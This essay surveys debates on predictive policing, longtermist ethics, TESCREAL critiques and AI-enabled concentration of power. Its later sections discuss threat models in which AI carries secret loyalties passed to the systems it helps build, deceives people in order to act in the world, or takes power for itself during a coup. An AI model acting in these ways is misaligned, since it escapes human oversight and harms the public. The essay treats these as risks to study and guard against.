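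Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested the idea with data from Oakland, California, in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They studied drug crime because a national health survey provided an estimate of drug use that didn't come from the police. They combined the survey with a statistical model of Oakland's population and estimated that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. But drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two clusters of largely poor, non-white neighborhoods than elsewhere.

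Lum and Isaac then gave the police records to an algorithm published by PredPol, a leading vendor. The algorithm was based on earthquake models and used only the type, place and time of past crimes. For each day of 2011, they recorded which areas it would have selected for extra patrols. Black residents would have faced this targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at roughly equal rates. In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would discover 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and they added those discoveries to the data. The algorithm's forecasts for the targeted areas rose further and further above those for the rest of the city.

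PredPol told Mic that it did not predict drug crimes, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the argument applied to any police records that reflect uneven attention or reporting. The simulation also shows that even representative data would become unrepresentative once extra patrols began to find extra crime. This reply explains well how the bias arises, but it doesn't establish how strong the effect is for a crime such as car theft, which victims usually report wherever they live.

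The Markup (2021) points out that the Oakland experiment did not use predictions that any police department had acted on. PredPol's founders did study the program in use in Los Angeles, and said that people of color made up about the same share of arrests whether software or human analysts chose the locations. A reformer may find that reassuring, but an abolitionist can accept the result and object that the software continued the existing racial pattern of arrests. Lum and Isaac add that software can make the pattern harder to challenge, since a police chief no longer has to justify the choice of neighborhood personally.

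*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a mathematical model to prove why the feedback loop occurs. Including crimes that residents report weakens the loop but can't remove it. The paper also shows how to adjust the data before it enters the program so that, in the model, the program learns the true crime rate. If this works in practice, it answers the charge that predictions confirm themselves, but it doesn't address Benjamin's view that sending more police is the wrong response to a high crime rate.

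### Abolition or reform in Los Angeles

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a community group founded in 2011 and based in the city's Skid Row neighborhood, has campaigned against the Los Angeles Police Department's (LAPD's) use of data. The coalition's *Co-optation and Counterinsurgency in Surveillance Reform* describes Operation LASER, a program that ran from 2011 to 2019 and used Palantir software to score people on how likely they were to commit crimes. One-fifth of those whom police labeled "chronic offenders" had no previous arrest or police contact. Nearly half of the people targeted were Black, in a city where Black people are less than a tenth of the population. LASER also marked zones for intensive patrols, and in six months of 2016 police killed six men and boys in or near them. The deaths alone do not show that LASER was to blame, because officers might have patrolled some of those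 streets heavily without it, but the coalition says the program's designers used the racial makeup of neighborhoods to choose zones.

LASER ended in April 2019 after a public campaign, and the department dropped PredPol a year later. That same month, the department announced a new data program, promising efficiency and accountability. PredPol renamed itself Geolitica and began to advertise "Data-Driven Community Policing". A law professor had already suggested to the department and to another vendor that they present such technology as a way to hold police accountable, and had told the vendor that its product need not work any differently.

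The coalition concludes from this history that reform helps the police survive criticism. It especially criticizes what it calls surveillance bureaucracy, laws under which police write policies for their own technology and report on its effects. New York City passed such a law in 2020, and within months its supporters complained that the police had tried to evade it. A reformer who recommended similar rules to the LAPD told its officials privately that no surveillance proposal had ever been permanently rejected under such rules. The coalition also objects to how reform is funded. The Policing Project at New York University, which helped write the LAPD's rules for body cameras, receives money from Axon, and the department later paid Axon $36 million for cameras and related services.

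These cases are good evidence against letting the police oversee themselves. They are weaker evidence for abolition, because organized residents ended two programs while the department remained in place. The coalition would answer that the programs' replacements make those victories look temporary. *Before the Bullet Hits the Body* (2018), its earlier report on predictive policing, did not ask for transparency or oversight. Many reformers, by contrast, would accept an enforceable ban on particular tools, with outside inspection to detect renamed versions.

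### Judges and the demand for protection

Getting rid of risk scores returns the decision to judges, who may be worse. The strongest evidence of this is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, which compares judges' decisions about release before trial with those an algorithm would have made. The algorithm's choices could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while lowering the Black and Hispanic share of the jail population. Judges seemed to treat irrelevant details as informative. A later paper co-written by the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the same researchers, observes that judges release many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones, and that the same judge may treat similar cases differently from day to day.

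These gains are estimates that assume courts follow the algorithm, but judges do so only in part. In an experiment reviewed in *Man and machine* (2026), judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. The review also reports that such advice reduced false positives for both Black and white defendants but had an unequal racial impact among high-risk defendants. In a small study of 62 judges, some outperformed the algorithm, apparently because they knew which additional facts mattered. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) notes that reducing the bias in a score "will not necessarily reduce bias in use". It reports that judges in Virginia changed their sentencing when a risk tool was introduced but gradually relied on it less, and that some of their departures from it took account of a defendant's race.

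The evidence still suggests that a well-designed score predicts better than an unaided judge. Abolitionists object that the comparison assumes somebody must go to jail. Yet a court could use an accurate score to detain fewer people without increasing crime. An abolitionist who opposed even that use would have to argue that the tool will eventually strengthen the system, and that this harm outweighs the benefit of sparing people time in jail.

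Many people in heavily policed neighborhoods also want protection from crime. Lum and Isaac note that members of the public report many of the crimes in police databases, so residents are asking officers to come. If police clear fewer than half of violent crimes, a neighborhood can suffer from constant stops and unsolved shootings at the same time. Tawana Petty, a data-justice organizer in Detroit, told Science Friday that surveillance and safety are different, and that facial recognition does not make people in a mostly Black city safe. A resident who agrees may still want an officer to answer an emergency call. The coalition proposes health care, meals, political education and community self-defense that are independent of the state. Its essay does not explain who would investigate a murder, which is a serious gap in a proposal to abolish the police.

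### Whose safety

In the preface to *Race after Technology*, Benjamin recalls growing up near Crenshaw Boulevard in Los Angeles, in a "carceral web" where other people's safety depended on "our containment". "Carceral" refers to policing, prisons and the wider apparatus of punishment and surveillance. The political scientist Naomi Murakawa makes a related historical argument in *The First Civil Right*. In the 1940s the Truman administration promised Black Americans a right to safety from "lawless violence", chiefly attacks by white mobs. Murakawa argues that this implied some violence was lawful. Reformers worked to make police more professional and procedures more regular, and their work contributed to the growth of American prisons.

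In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, published by Tech Policy Press, Chen (2023) applies the warning to AI. The Biden administration had just used the phrase "AI safety" to cover both discrimination and the dangers of frontier models. Chen, the policy director of the research institute Data & Society, feared that such a broad term would reduce political demands to audits, standards and reporting requirements. Companies would document their practices better but keep collecting data and weakening workers' power. The analogy fits rules that only regulate how a company builds a system, but it fits less well when people in AI safety want to stop a system from being built at all.

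Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, tested whether research on AI safety leaves out harm to Black people. They draw on the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argues that the modern West treated one kind of person, the white, middle-class, supposedly rational man, as the human being in general. She calls this figure Man. Europeans defined Man by contrast with Black and Indigenous people, whom they cast as less than human, and used the contrast to justify slavery and colonialism. People can therefore speak of humanity's welfare while thinking only of Man's. Silva and Oduro suspect that AI safety researchers do this when they class some harms as catastrophes and racial harm as mere bias. They also cite a contested claim that the field's ideas descend partly from eugenics.

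The study covered the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. A language model sorted the papers into AI ethics, AI safety, reliability and general machine learning. A second model from the same family reread the ethics and safety candidates and coded their methods, the harms they mentioned and their treatment of race. This left 4,226 papers on ethics and 2,182 on safety. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of all accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics papers.

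Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. Six mentioned it only as a dataset label, and two discussed it substantially. None made race central or named Black communities. About 11% of safety papers mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Nearly 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements, while about 1% studied people. Across both fields, 254 papers focused on race, and only 3 described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. Some of the others found that toxic language filters harm speakers of African American English. These filters are a safety measure, but the researchers presented the harm as an ethics problem.

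Part of the result follows from the definitions. Silva and Oduro defined safety narrowly, as work on misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk, because company policies on frontier models define it that way. They classified papers on social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper treated bias mainly as a frontier-safety problem. They acknowledge this and offer three checks that they say do not depend on the labels. One of these, how often safety papers mention race, does depend on them, because the rules had already excluded most papers on bias from safety. Another check is where research on race appears. Three ethics conferences published 55% of it but only 2.5% of all the papers. This suggests that machine learning in general neglects race, but it is weaker evidence about safety in particular.

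Abstracts are also a poor guide to whose welfare researchers care about. The same coding found only 28 safety papers, or 1.3%, on controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, although such dangers are the field's main public justification. More than a third of safety abstracts described no harm. Much of the failure to mention race may therefore come from a technical style of writing that seldom mentions people. Wynter's argument could still explain why that style seems normal, but the counts can't show that it does.

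The coding seems fairly reliable on race. Labels from another company's model matched the original labels almost perfectly on which papers named Black communities, and one author reviewed the cases where the two differed. Coverage is a larger problem, because the study left out journals, workshops and preprints, where much safety research appears. Silva and Oduro plan to add journals and workshops, and to code a sample of full texts to see whether safety papers that don't mention race in their abstracts discuss it elsewhere.

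## Counting all lives: consequentialist ethics and expert-led governance

Wynter objects that people who speak of humanity often mean only part of it. This is also a mistake under the ethics common in AI safety, which counts everyone's wellbeing equally, often including that of people not yet born.

Effective altruists have a method for acting on this belief. They compare problems by scale, tractability and neglect, which they can combine in one product:

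Good done per extra dollar = good done by solving the whole problem × share of it solved by each 1% rise in spending × percentage rise in spending that the dollar buys

The last factor measures neglect. Suppose two diseases do equal harm and respond equally well to effort, but governments spend $1 billion a year on one and $10 million on the other. An extra $1 million raises spending on the well-funded disease by 0.1% and on the neglected one by 10%, so it does about a hundred times as much good when spent on the neglected disease. Donors who reason this way have given a great deal of money to help people whom rich countries usually ignore. *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism* (Berkey, 2017) mentions malaria nets, deworming programs and cash for poor households among the causes recommended by GiveWell, the movement's charity evaluator.

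Concern for future people is also familiar. The writer Ozy Brennan points out in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that climate policy already depends on it. Higher gas prices hurt people who have to get to work today, and many of the people they protect from rising seas don't exist yet. Extinction would be worse than a rising sea because nobody could repair it later. 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* therefore puts survival first, arguing that a civilization that survives can still solve its other problems.

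### Bostrom's calculation

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom put a number on what extinction would destroy. He assumed a future of 10¹⁶ human lives, which is what a billion people at a time, each living for a century, would add up to over a billion years. The figure leaves out space colonies and digital minds. Bostrom then considered a cut in existential risk of one millionth of one percentage point, or one in 100 million:

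10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

The result is 100 million expected lives, with each life weighted by the probability of saving it. A 1% chance of saving 100 people, for example, counts as one expected life. By this measure, a barely perceptible improvement in humanity's chances is worth a hundred times as much as saving a million people for certain.

The multiplication is correct, but the result depends heavily on its assumptions. One is that it is a loss when a good life never begins. Many people reject this and hold that morality requires making people's lives good, but not creating more good lives. For them, the victims of extinction are the roughly eight billion people who would die in it, so the same cut in risk is worth 80 expected lives. Someone who expected the future to contain more misery than happiness might not want to prolong it.

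The length of the future matters just as much. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that estimates like Bostrom's are inflated. A simple calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% in every century. If humanity survives this century, it can expect about nine more. At a billion lives per century, cutting this century's risk by one in 100 million is then worth about 90 lives. To expect ten million centuries, people would have to lower the risk to around one in ten million per century and keep it there. Some longtermists expect a change of this kind because they think humanity is passing through a temporary "time of perils". *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) traces this idea to the astronomer Carl Sagan and acknowledges that it is controversial. Bostrom's conclusion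 therefore depends on the future being very safe for a very long time, which is in tension with alarm about the present.

The one-in-100-million reduction in risk is itself an assumption. No experiment could distinguish a project that lowers the risk by that much from one that raises it.

### The argument for strong longtermism

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that the most important feature of today's actions is their effect more than a century from now, and they try to supply estimates for real projects. In one example from Elliott Thornley's *Summary* of the paper, spending $1.2 billion to find the remaining large asteroids would lower the risk of extinction in the next hundred years by one in 300 billion. In another, spending $250 billion on health systems to prevent pandemics would lower that risk by about one in 2.2 million. The best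 charities that help people now save about one life for every $4,000.

Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate of the expected future population is at least 10²⁴. The table repeats their calculation with smaller populations.

| Expected future lives | Lives per $100, asteroid detection | Lives per $100, pandemic prevention |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 0.00003 | 0.018 |
| 10¹⁶ | 0.003 | 1.8 |
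| 10²⁴ | 300,000 | 180 million |

The figure of 10¹⁴ assumes that humanity stays on Earth, with ten billion lives per century, and has only a 0.1% chance of lasting a billion years. On that estimate, pandemic prevention does slightly less good per dollar than the best present-day charities, and asteroid detection does far less. With Bostrom's 10¹⁶, pandemic prevention does far more good per dollar than those charities, but asteroid detection still does less. The very large numbers in the last row come from the possibility that people will settle space or create digital minds.

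Greaves and MacAskill answer the worry that effects fade with time by arguing that survival and extinction are both persistent states, meaning each tends to last once it begins. An action that tips the world from one to the other therefore has lasting effects. Artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, may be another source of lasting effects. If its makers give it good values, they may prevent a vast number of bad lives, which matters even to people who see no loss in lives that never begin.

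So far the argument concerns which actions have the best results. Greaves and MacAskill add a principle to show what people ought to do. If some actions have much better effects than all others, require little sacrifice and violate no serious moral constraint, a person should take one of them. Donating to pandemic prevention and supporting work on safe AI both meet these conditions.

Even supporters disagree about how many decisions longtermism should govern. *The scope of longtermism* (Thorstad 2021) suggests that it governs fewer than many longtermists suppose. Greaves and Tarsney think the usual argument establishes only a "minimal" longtermism, which might call for spending less than 2% of world output on guarding against dangerous technologies. Under an "expansive" longtermism, effects on the far future would decide nearly every choice, and might still do so after more than half of world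 output was devoted to improving it. They find the case for this version much more speculative.

### A risk to people now alive

Many advocates of AI safety do not need to appeal to future lives, since extinction would also kill everyone now alive. If a program of research and regulation lowered the risk of extinction from AI by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save eight million expected lives in the present population. Saving as many through the best charities, at $4,000 per life, would cost $32 billion, so a cheaper program would be a better use of money even if future lives counted for nothing. The same reasoning gives little support to asteroid detection, which would save less than one expected life among people now living. It supports work on AI safety only if the risk is sizeable and people can reduce it.

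Häggström still thinks the longtermist argument for AI safety is valid but has become less keen to use it in public. Invoking the interests of people thousands of years from now is a roundabout way to persuade someone whose own family may be in danger, and it can make the problem seem less urgent than it is.

The choice of argument still affects policy, especially on how long to delay. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, notes that a person who cares a lot about people now alive has a reason to hurry, because they are dying all the time and better technology might save them. About 60 million people die each year. If safe advanced AI could prevent all those deaths, a generous assumption, a year's delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points to benefit the present population. For a longtermist who counts 10¹⁶ future lives, a reduction of six in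 a billion would be enough. Both may want stricter rules today, but the longtermist has reason to keep them much longer.

### From moral arithmetic to expert institutions

The consequentialist case for technocratic governance depends on the nature of the danger as well as on counting everyone's wellbeing. A society cannot learn to prevent extinction by trial and error, so somebody has to foresee it, and voters have no past cases to judge by. Greaves and Tarsney suggest training more professional forecasters and using their predictions in policy. For AI, much of the work consists of evaluations, which test whether a model has dangerous abilities. In 2023, for example, OpenAI made persuasion one of the four main categories of ability it would monitor. Persuasion is a concern, Häggström explains, because an AI without robots could still act in the world through people it had deceived. Evaluations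 in one country achieve little if developers elsewhere ignore them, so supporters also want treaties.

Bostrom takes this line of thought furthest. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls have been white (beneficial) or gray (somewhat harmful), but the urn may contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nuclear weapons need several kilograms of material that is hard to produce. If a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to make one, many cities would have been lost.

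According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from committing a grave crime, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

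Bostrom thinks states would need to watch everybody if individuals could kill millions with ordinary materials. He imagines a "freedom tag", worn around the neck and fitted with cameras and microphones. AI would interpret the recordings in real time and pass suspicious ones to officers, who could question the wearer or send police or a drone. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Domestic surveillance would do much less to stop states with strong reasons to attack first or race one another, so Bostrom looks to a global authority able to restrain them. He gives the race to superintelligence as a real example, since a developer may release an unsafe system to keep its lead. AI therefore supports his case for global governance more directly than his case for freedom tags, unless it also helps individuals learn to build weapons.

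Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true, and he gives no overall verdict on surveillance or world government. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a bad ideology might never face a rival if it captured a world government. He suggests beginning with narrower measures, such as closer monitoring of biology laboratories, and designing any surveillance system so that several independent parties must consent to its use. But he argues that governments may have to build the system before a specific danger appears, because they might get only hours of warning, and that some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting. For the purposes of the hypothesis, a dominant superpower could fill the role of a global authority.

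The safeguards would do little to reassure the groups that campaigned against predictive policing in Los Angeles. Bostrom wants surveillance to be used to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns, but the officers watching the recordings would have to decide what looked suspicious. The groups' objection to existing programs is that police make such decisions along racial lines.

### Decisive actors at decisive moments

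Longtermists seldom set out a theory of power, but their advice implies that a few people, at a few moments, can settle what happens for a very long time, and that influencing those people is the best way to change the future. Greaves and Tarsney address their minimal longtermism to "key decision-makers", meaning philanthropists, talented people choosing careers and some policymakers. Bostrom closes with advice to readers in a position to influence policing or global governance. The idea of persistent states explains the interest in timing. If the makers of the first superintelligent system fix its values, persuading a small group of engineers beforehand may achieve more than persuading millions of voters afterwards.

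Bostrom's account of the atomic bomb illustrates both the promise and the weakness of this theory. The physicist Leo Szilard saw the danger early and enlisted Albert Einstein, and their letter to President Roosevelt helped move the American government to act. The government then built the bomb and used it on Japanese cities. Many of the scientists later favored international control of atomic energy, but by then they had little say. They had reached the government at the decisive moment without changing its goals. A structural critic would add that experts rarely prevail over an institution's interests unless organized people support them.

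The theory also gives the public only a small role in the decisions, and some safety researchers now fear that a few people could use AI to seize power.

### Institutions

Critics made a similar complaint about effective altruism before AI became its main concern. In *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* (2015), the philosopher Amia Srinivasan objected that the movement largely takes existing institutions for granted and asks what an individual can do within them, even though those institutions cause much of the misery. In *Against "Effective Altruism"* (2021), Alice Crary faulted its method, arguing that a demand for measurable results counts against political movements because nobody can measure in advance what they will achieve.

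Berkey replies that effective altruism's core commitments don't rule out institutional reform. If the evidence favored it, effective altruists should spend most of their time and money on it. They already accept a small chance of a large benefit when they work on existential risk, so they cannot dismiss a political campaign merely because it will probably fail. But critics who think work on existential risk is misguided must explain why their own unlikely reforms should come before both malaria nets and preventing extinction. Knowledge at Wharton, introducing an interview with Berkey, compares the effective altruist to a doctor who treats a wounded soldier instead of only protesting against the war. Reform also takes time, and Berkey observes that many of the people it would help are not those who need help now.

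This is a good answer to the claim that effective altruists must ignore institutions, but a weaker answer to Crary, because the promise to follow the evidence relies on the standard of evidence that she disputes. Broi (2019), in *Effective altruism and systemic change*, therefore criticizes the movement's working assumptions rather than its principles. One is diminishing returns, the idea that the first dollar spent on a problem does the most good. Political campaigns can have increasing returns instead. A union that needs a majority of the votes in a workplace gains nothing from the first 49%, so someone who judged the campaign by its early results would abandon it.

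### Rights and distribution

Adding up lives also raises an old objection to consequentialism, that a large enough total could justify almost any treatment of a minority. Greaves and MacAskill's principle avoids this because it applies only where no action violates a serious moral constraint. This restriction makes the principle more acceptable but limits its use. It supports a donation or a change of career but cannot justify making everyone wear a freedom tag. Anyone who defends mass surveillance by the number of future lives needs a further argument about when the stakes override rights.

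The principle doesn't settle who should pay, either. Two percent of world output is more than $2 trillion a year, and raising it by taxing the rich would do less harm than cutting health care for the poor. An aggregative consequentialist can agree, since a dollar usually matters more to a poor person. But if the money really bought millions of expected lives per $100, even a very unfair way of raising it would pass the test. Greaves and Tarsney acknowledge that if longtermism called for spending, say, 80% of world output on the far future, some people would take this as proof that the reasoning was wrong.

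### Tiny probabilities

Greaves and MacAskill regard the charge of fanaticism as one of the most pressing objections to their view. A donor with $1 billion could almost certainly help a great many people. It seems fanatical to spend the money instead on AI alignment, for a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe.

Their first reply is that refusing to be fanatical has strange consequences of its own. A person might be offered a near-certain chance of saving a thousand people, then a slightly smaller chance of saving a million, then a slightly smaller one again of saving a billion, and so on. Each step looks like an improvement, yet enough steps lead to a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. To stop, the person must hold that at some point a slight loss of probability outweighs any gain, however large. Ozy Brennan describes how effective altruists talk about "getting off the crazy train"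 before such reasoning leads to atrocities, and admits that they struggle to give a principled reason for getting off at one stop instead of the next.

The other reply is that the probabilities may not be so small. People wear seat belts even though the chance of dying on a given trip is much smaller than one in 100,000. Brennan adds that people who devote their careers to AI risk generally expect very powerful AI this century and do not see themselves as betting on a one-in-a-billion chance. This is the better reply for AI, but it means the argument depends much less on the size of the future, because an advocate who says the danger is large and near can base the case on people alive now.

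### The TESCREAL thesis

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres attack the tradition behind these arguments, which they call TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping movements. Transhumanists favor using technology to enhance human beings. Extropians and cosmists look forward to settling space and creating new kinds of mind, while singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalists, the community around Yudkowsky, try to improve people's reasoning. The other two movements are effective altruism and longtermism.

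In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the effort to build AGI descend from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say the eugenicists' racism, ableism and class prejudice remain widespread in that effort, and that this leads to systems that harm marginalized groups and concentrate power. They also say that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders escape accountability. They want researchers to give up on AGI and instead build systems for defined tasks, which they can test for safety. Torres argues in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that the people who celebrate AI and the people who fear it share these origins.

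Häggström's reply in effect accuses Gebru and Torres of arguing from guilt by association. He calls their method "grievance archaeology" and says they quote Geoffrey Hinton unfairly. Hinton had called the replacement of humans by machines a more serious threat than bias, but according to Häggström, they cut the end of the sentence, where Hinton added that bias is happening now and needs urgent attention. Häggström concedes part of Torres's case, because the heads of leading laboratories have endorsed warnings about extinction while racing to build more powerful systems.

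Ozy Brennan accepts that the movements share assumptions that outsiders should know about, but denies that they form one ideology. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while Andreessen wants to speed it up. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who a medieval peasant would think agree about nearly everything. Brennan also thinks Torres mistakes thought experiments for plans, when philosophers use repugnant cases to test principles and often hope to find a reason to reject the conclusion.

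An idea's origins cannot show that it is false, and Bostrom's arithmetic contradicts eugenics in one important respect, because it gives every life the same weight. The origins could still matter if an old prejudice survived in a premise, most likely in the definition of existential risk, which covers the loss of humanity's "potential" as well as extinction. Somebody has to decide which futures fulfill that potential, and a person who ranks people by intelligence will decide differently from one who doesn't. To support their charge, Gebru and Torres would need to show that such a ranking influences present arguments or decisions. The warning that AI may kill everyone now alive doesn't depend on ranking people. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, possibly a permanent one, and so is close to Yudkowsky in practice.

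## Safety researchers on coups and the loss of human leverage

Longtermists who want to influence a few key decision-makers have to consider what keeps those people in check. Since 2025, some AI safety researchers have taken up this question and treated concentrated power as a central risk. Their theory of power is that rulers and companies serve other people partly because they need their cooperation. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and a public that mostly obeys the law, and a company needs workers and customers. These people have leverage because they can refuse to cooperate, and they would lose much of it if AI could replace them.

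### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues set out this theory in most detail in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They call an institution "aligned" to the extent that it gives people what they want, borrowing the word safety researchers use for machines. They think the economy, culture and the state are fairly well aligned today. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and boycotting. The rest of the alignment comes from the institutions' need for human work, which is easy to overlook because every economy and state so far has had it.

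In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and workers received around 60% of national income for over a century. Someone can buy a coffee because other people find it worthwhile to grow, ship and brew it, and because the buyer also earns money by doing something useful. Nobody has to care about the buyer for this to work. Kulveit and colleagues describe the state in similar terms, following the historical sociologist Charles Tilly. Governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, tax revenue and motivated soldiers. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its security forces, and badly harming the population they come from is risky.

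Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving, and people moved to others. AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work would leave them few tasks to move to. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to faster rivals, and countries would face similar pressure from one another. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages grow at first and collapse before automation is complete, so early wage growth would be a poor guide to later wages. As governments came to rely on taxes from AI profits, they would gain less from educating citizens or listening to them.

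Institutions could come to serve human interests less and less even if every AI system did what its owner asked and every owner acted sensibly. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but lose their influence over what the economy produces. In the worse one, businesses run by AI outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues count the permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe, and think it could end in extinction.

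Kulveit and colleagues warn that if people notice they are losing influence and use one institution to control another, they may only move the problem. If a government supports people whom AI has put out of work, they come to depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. Companies can also use their growing wealth to oppose regulation. The researchers recommend tracking human influence, for example by measuring how many major corporate decisions AI makes, and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. But they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more profit a rule forbids, the stronger the incentive to evade it.

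Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds Kulveit and colleagues' account too mechanical, because its feedback always makes matters worse and society slides toward disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects the prospect of advanced AI to provoke organized resistance and conflict before the technology arrives, much as a rumor can start a run on a sound bank. This criticism is somewhat unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance and explain why it might fail. But they don't show that it would fail, and their paper hardly discusses the fact that people who see their leverage shrinking have a reason to use it early.

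Gradual disempowerment is also hard to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that would define it clearly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) supplies part of a definition by separating dependence from disempowerment. If a city relied on AI to run its water supply, its residents would keep their power as long as they could still replace the system. The existential danger begins when people permanently lose the means to change such arrangements.

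People might also lose influence while they still have jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with chatbots, suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win the work but their output doesn't reflect human values, little of this loss would show up in employment figures.

### Coups without soldiers

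A coup usually needs the cooperation of many people. In August 1991, hard-liners in the Soviet government tried to take control of the country, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament, and the attempt collapsed within three days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse, allowing a very small group, or even one person, to seize power, including in an established democracy. Davidson studied how quickly AI might improve before turning to this threat, according to the host of the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

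A head of state has the most direct route to a coup, which is to have the government's AI systems built to obey one person. If those systems flew the drones, analyzed the intelligence and ran the ministries, that person would need the cooperation of few other people. Someone at an AI company could instead build a secret loyalty into a model that the army later adopts, and the model might pass that loyalty on to systems it helps to build. A few executives or officials could also keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan, hack and develop weapons better than anyone who opposed them.

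Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and to let outsiders check models for hidden loyalties. They also want several institutions to have access to the strongest models. Anthropic has adopted a version of the refusal rule in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how its model Claude should behave. According to a passage quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself".

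The comparison has an important weakness, because Anthropic writes the constitution and trains the model, and a general has no such control over a soldier's conscience. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, argue that the language of constitutions and virtue can obscure who holds power over an AI system's behavior. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, admits to some unease about that power, which he said had become concentrated in a few companies "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026).

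Some safety researchers still worry more about misaligned AI than about the people who control it, but the two dangers may be connected. A participant in an online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that plotters would have to trust AI to take power for them and couldn't easily use other people to control it at the same time. Their attempt could make it much easier for a misaligned system to take power for itself.

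### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare a future economy run by AI with countries that depend on oil. Many countries rich in natural resources have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine attribute much of it to incentives. A government that lives on resource income instead of taxes, which political scientists call a rentier state, has little financial reason to build schools beyond what it needs to export the resource.

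AI that replaced workers would give companies and other governments similar incentives. Drago and Laine think the effect could be stronger than with oil, which eventually runs out and still takes people to extract. They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, got 11.5% of its revenue from corporate taxes. If AI companies came to supply about 75%, as oil does in Saudi Arabia, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun.

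The argument implies that political rights rest partly on economic usefulness. A later forum essay, *Democracy Isn't Ready for the AI Revolution*, adds that ordinary people's leverage may be a historical exception. Industrialization brought workers together in cities and in businesses the economy depended on, so they could organize and hold costly strikes. Surveillance used to require many informants and police officers, and mass armies required ordinary people to risk their lives. AI could reduce the need for workers, informants, police officers and soldiers all at once.

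This explains how rights spread better than it explains how they last. Retired people do little paid work, but politicians court them because they vote in large numbers. Drago and Laine could reply that other people's work sustains the political system in which retired people vote. Usefulness isn't enough to secure rights either. Enslaved people in the American South grew the cotton on which the region's wealth depended, and the law gave them almost none. Workers have leverage when they can withhold their labor, and owners and governments have often used force to stop them from doing so.

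Within AI safety, a commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* objected that AI able to automate the whole economy would already be dangerous enough to kill everyone, so worry about jobs seems misplaced. The objection is persuasive only if such AI would probably escape control. If its owners could control it, they would have the power that Drago and Laine fear.

### How far this resembles structural critique

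Safety researchers and structural critics of corporate power both ask who depends on whom, and both expect wealth to buy political influence. But safety researchers mostly describe the danger as a break with the present, while structural critics see it as more of what already happens. For example, a tenant whose city council listens only to developers may not see unresponsive government as a new danger from AI.

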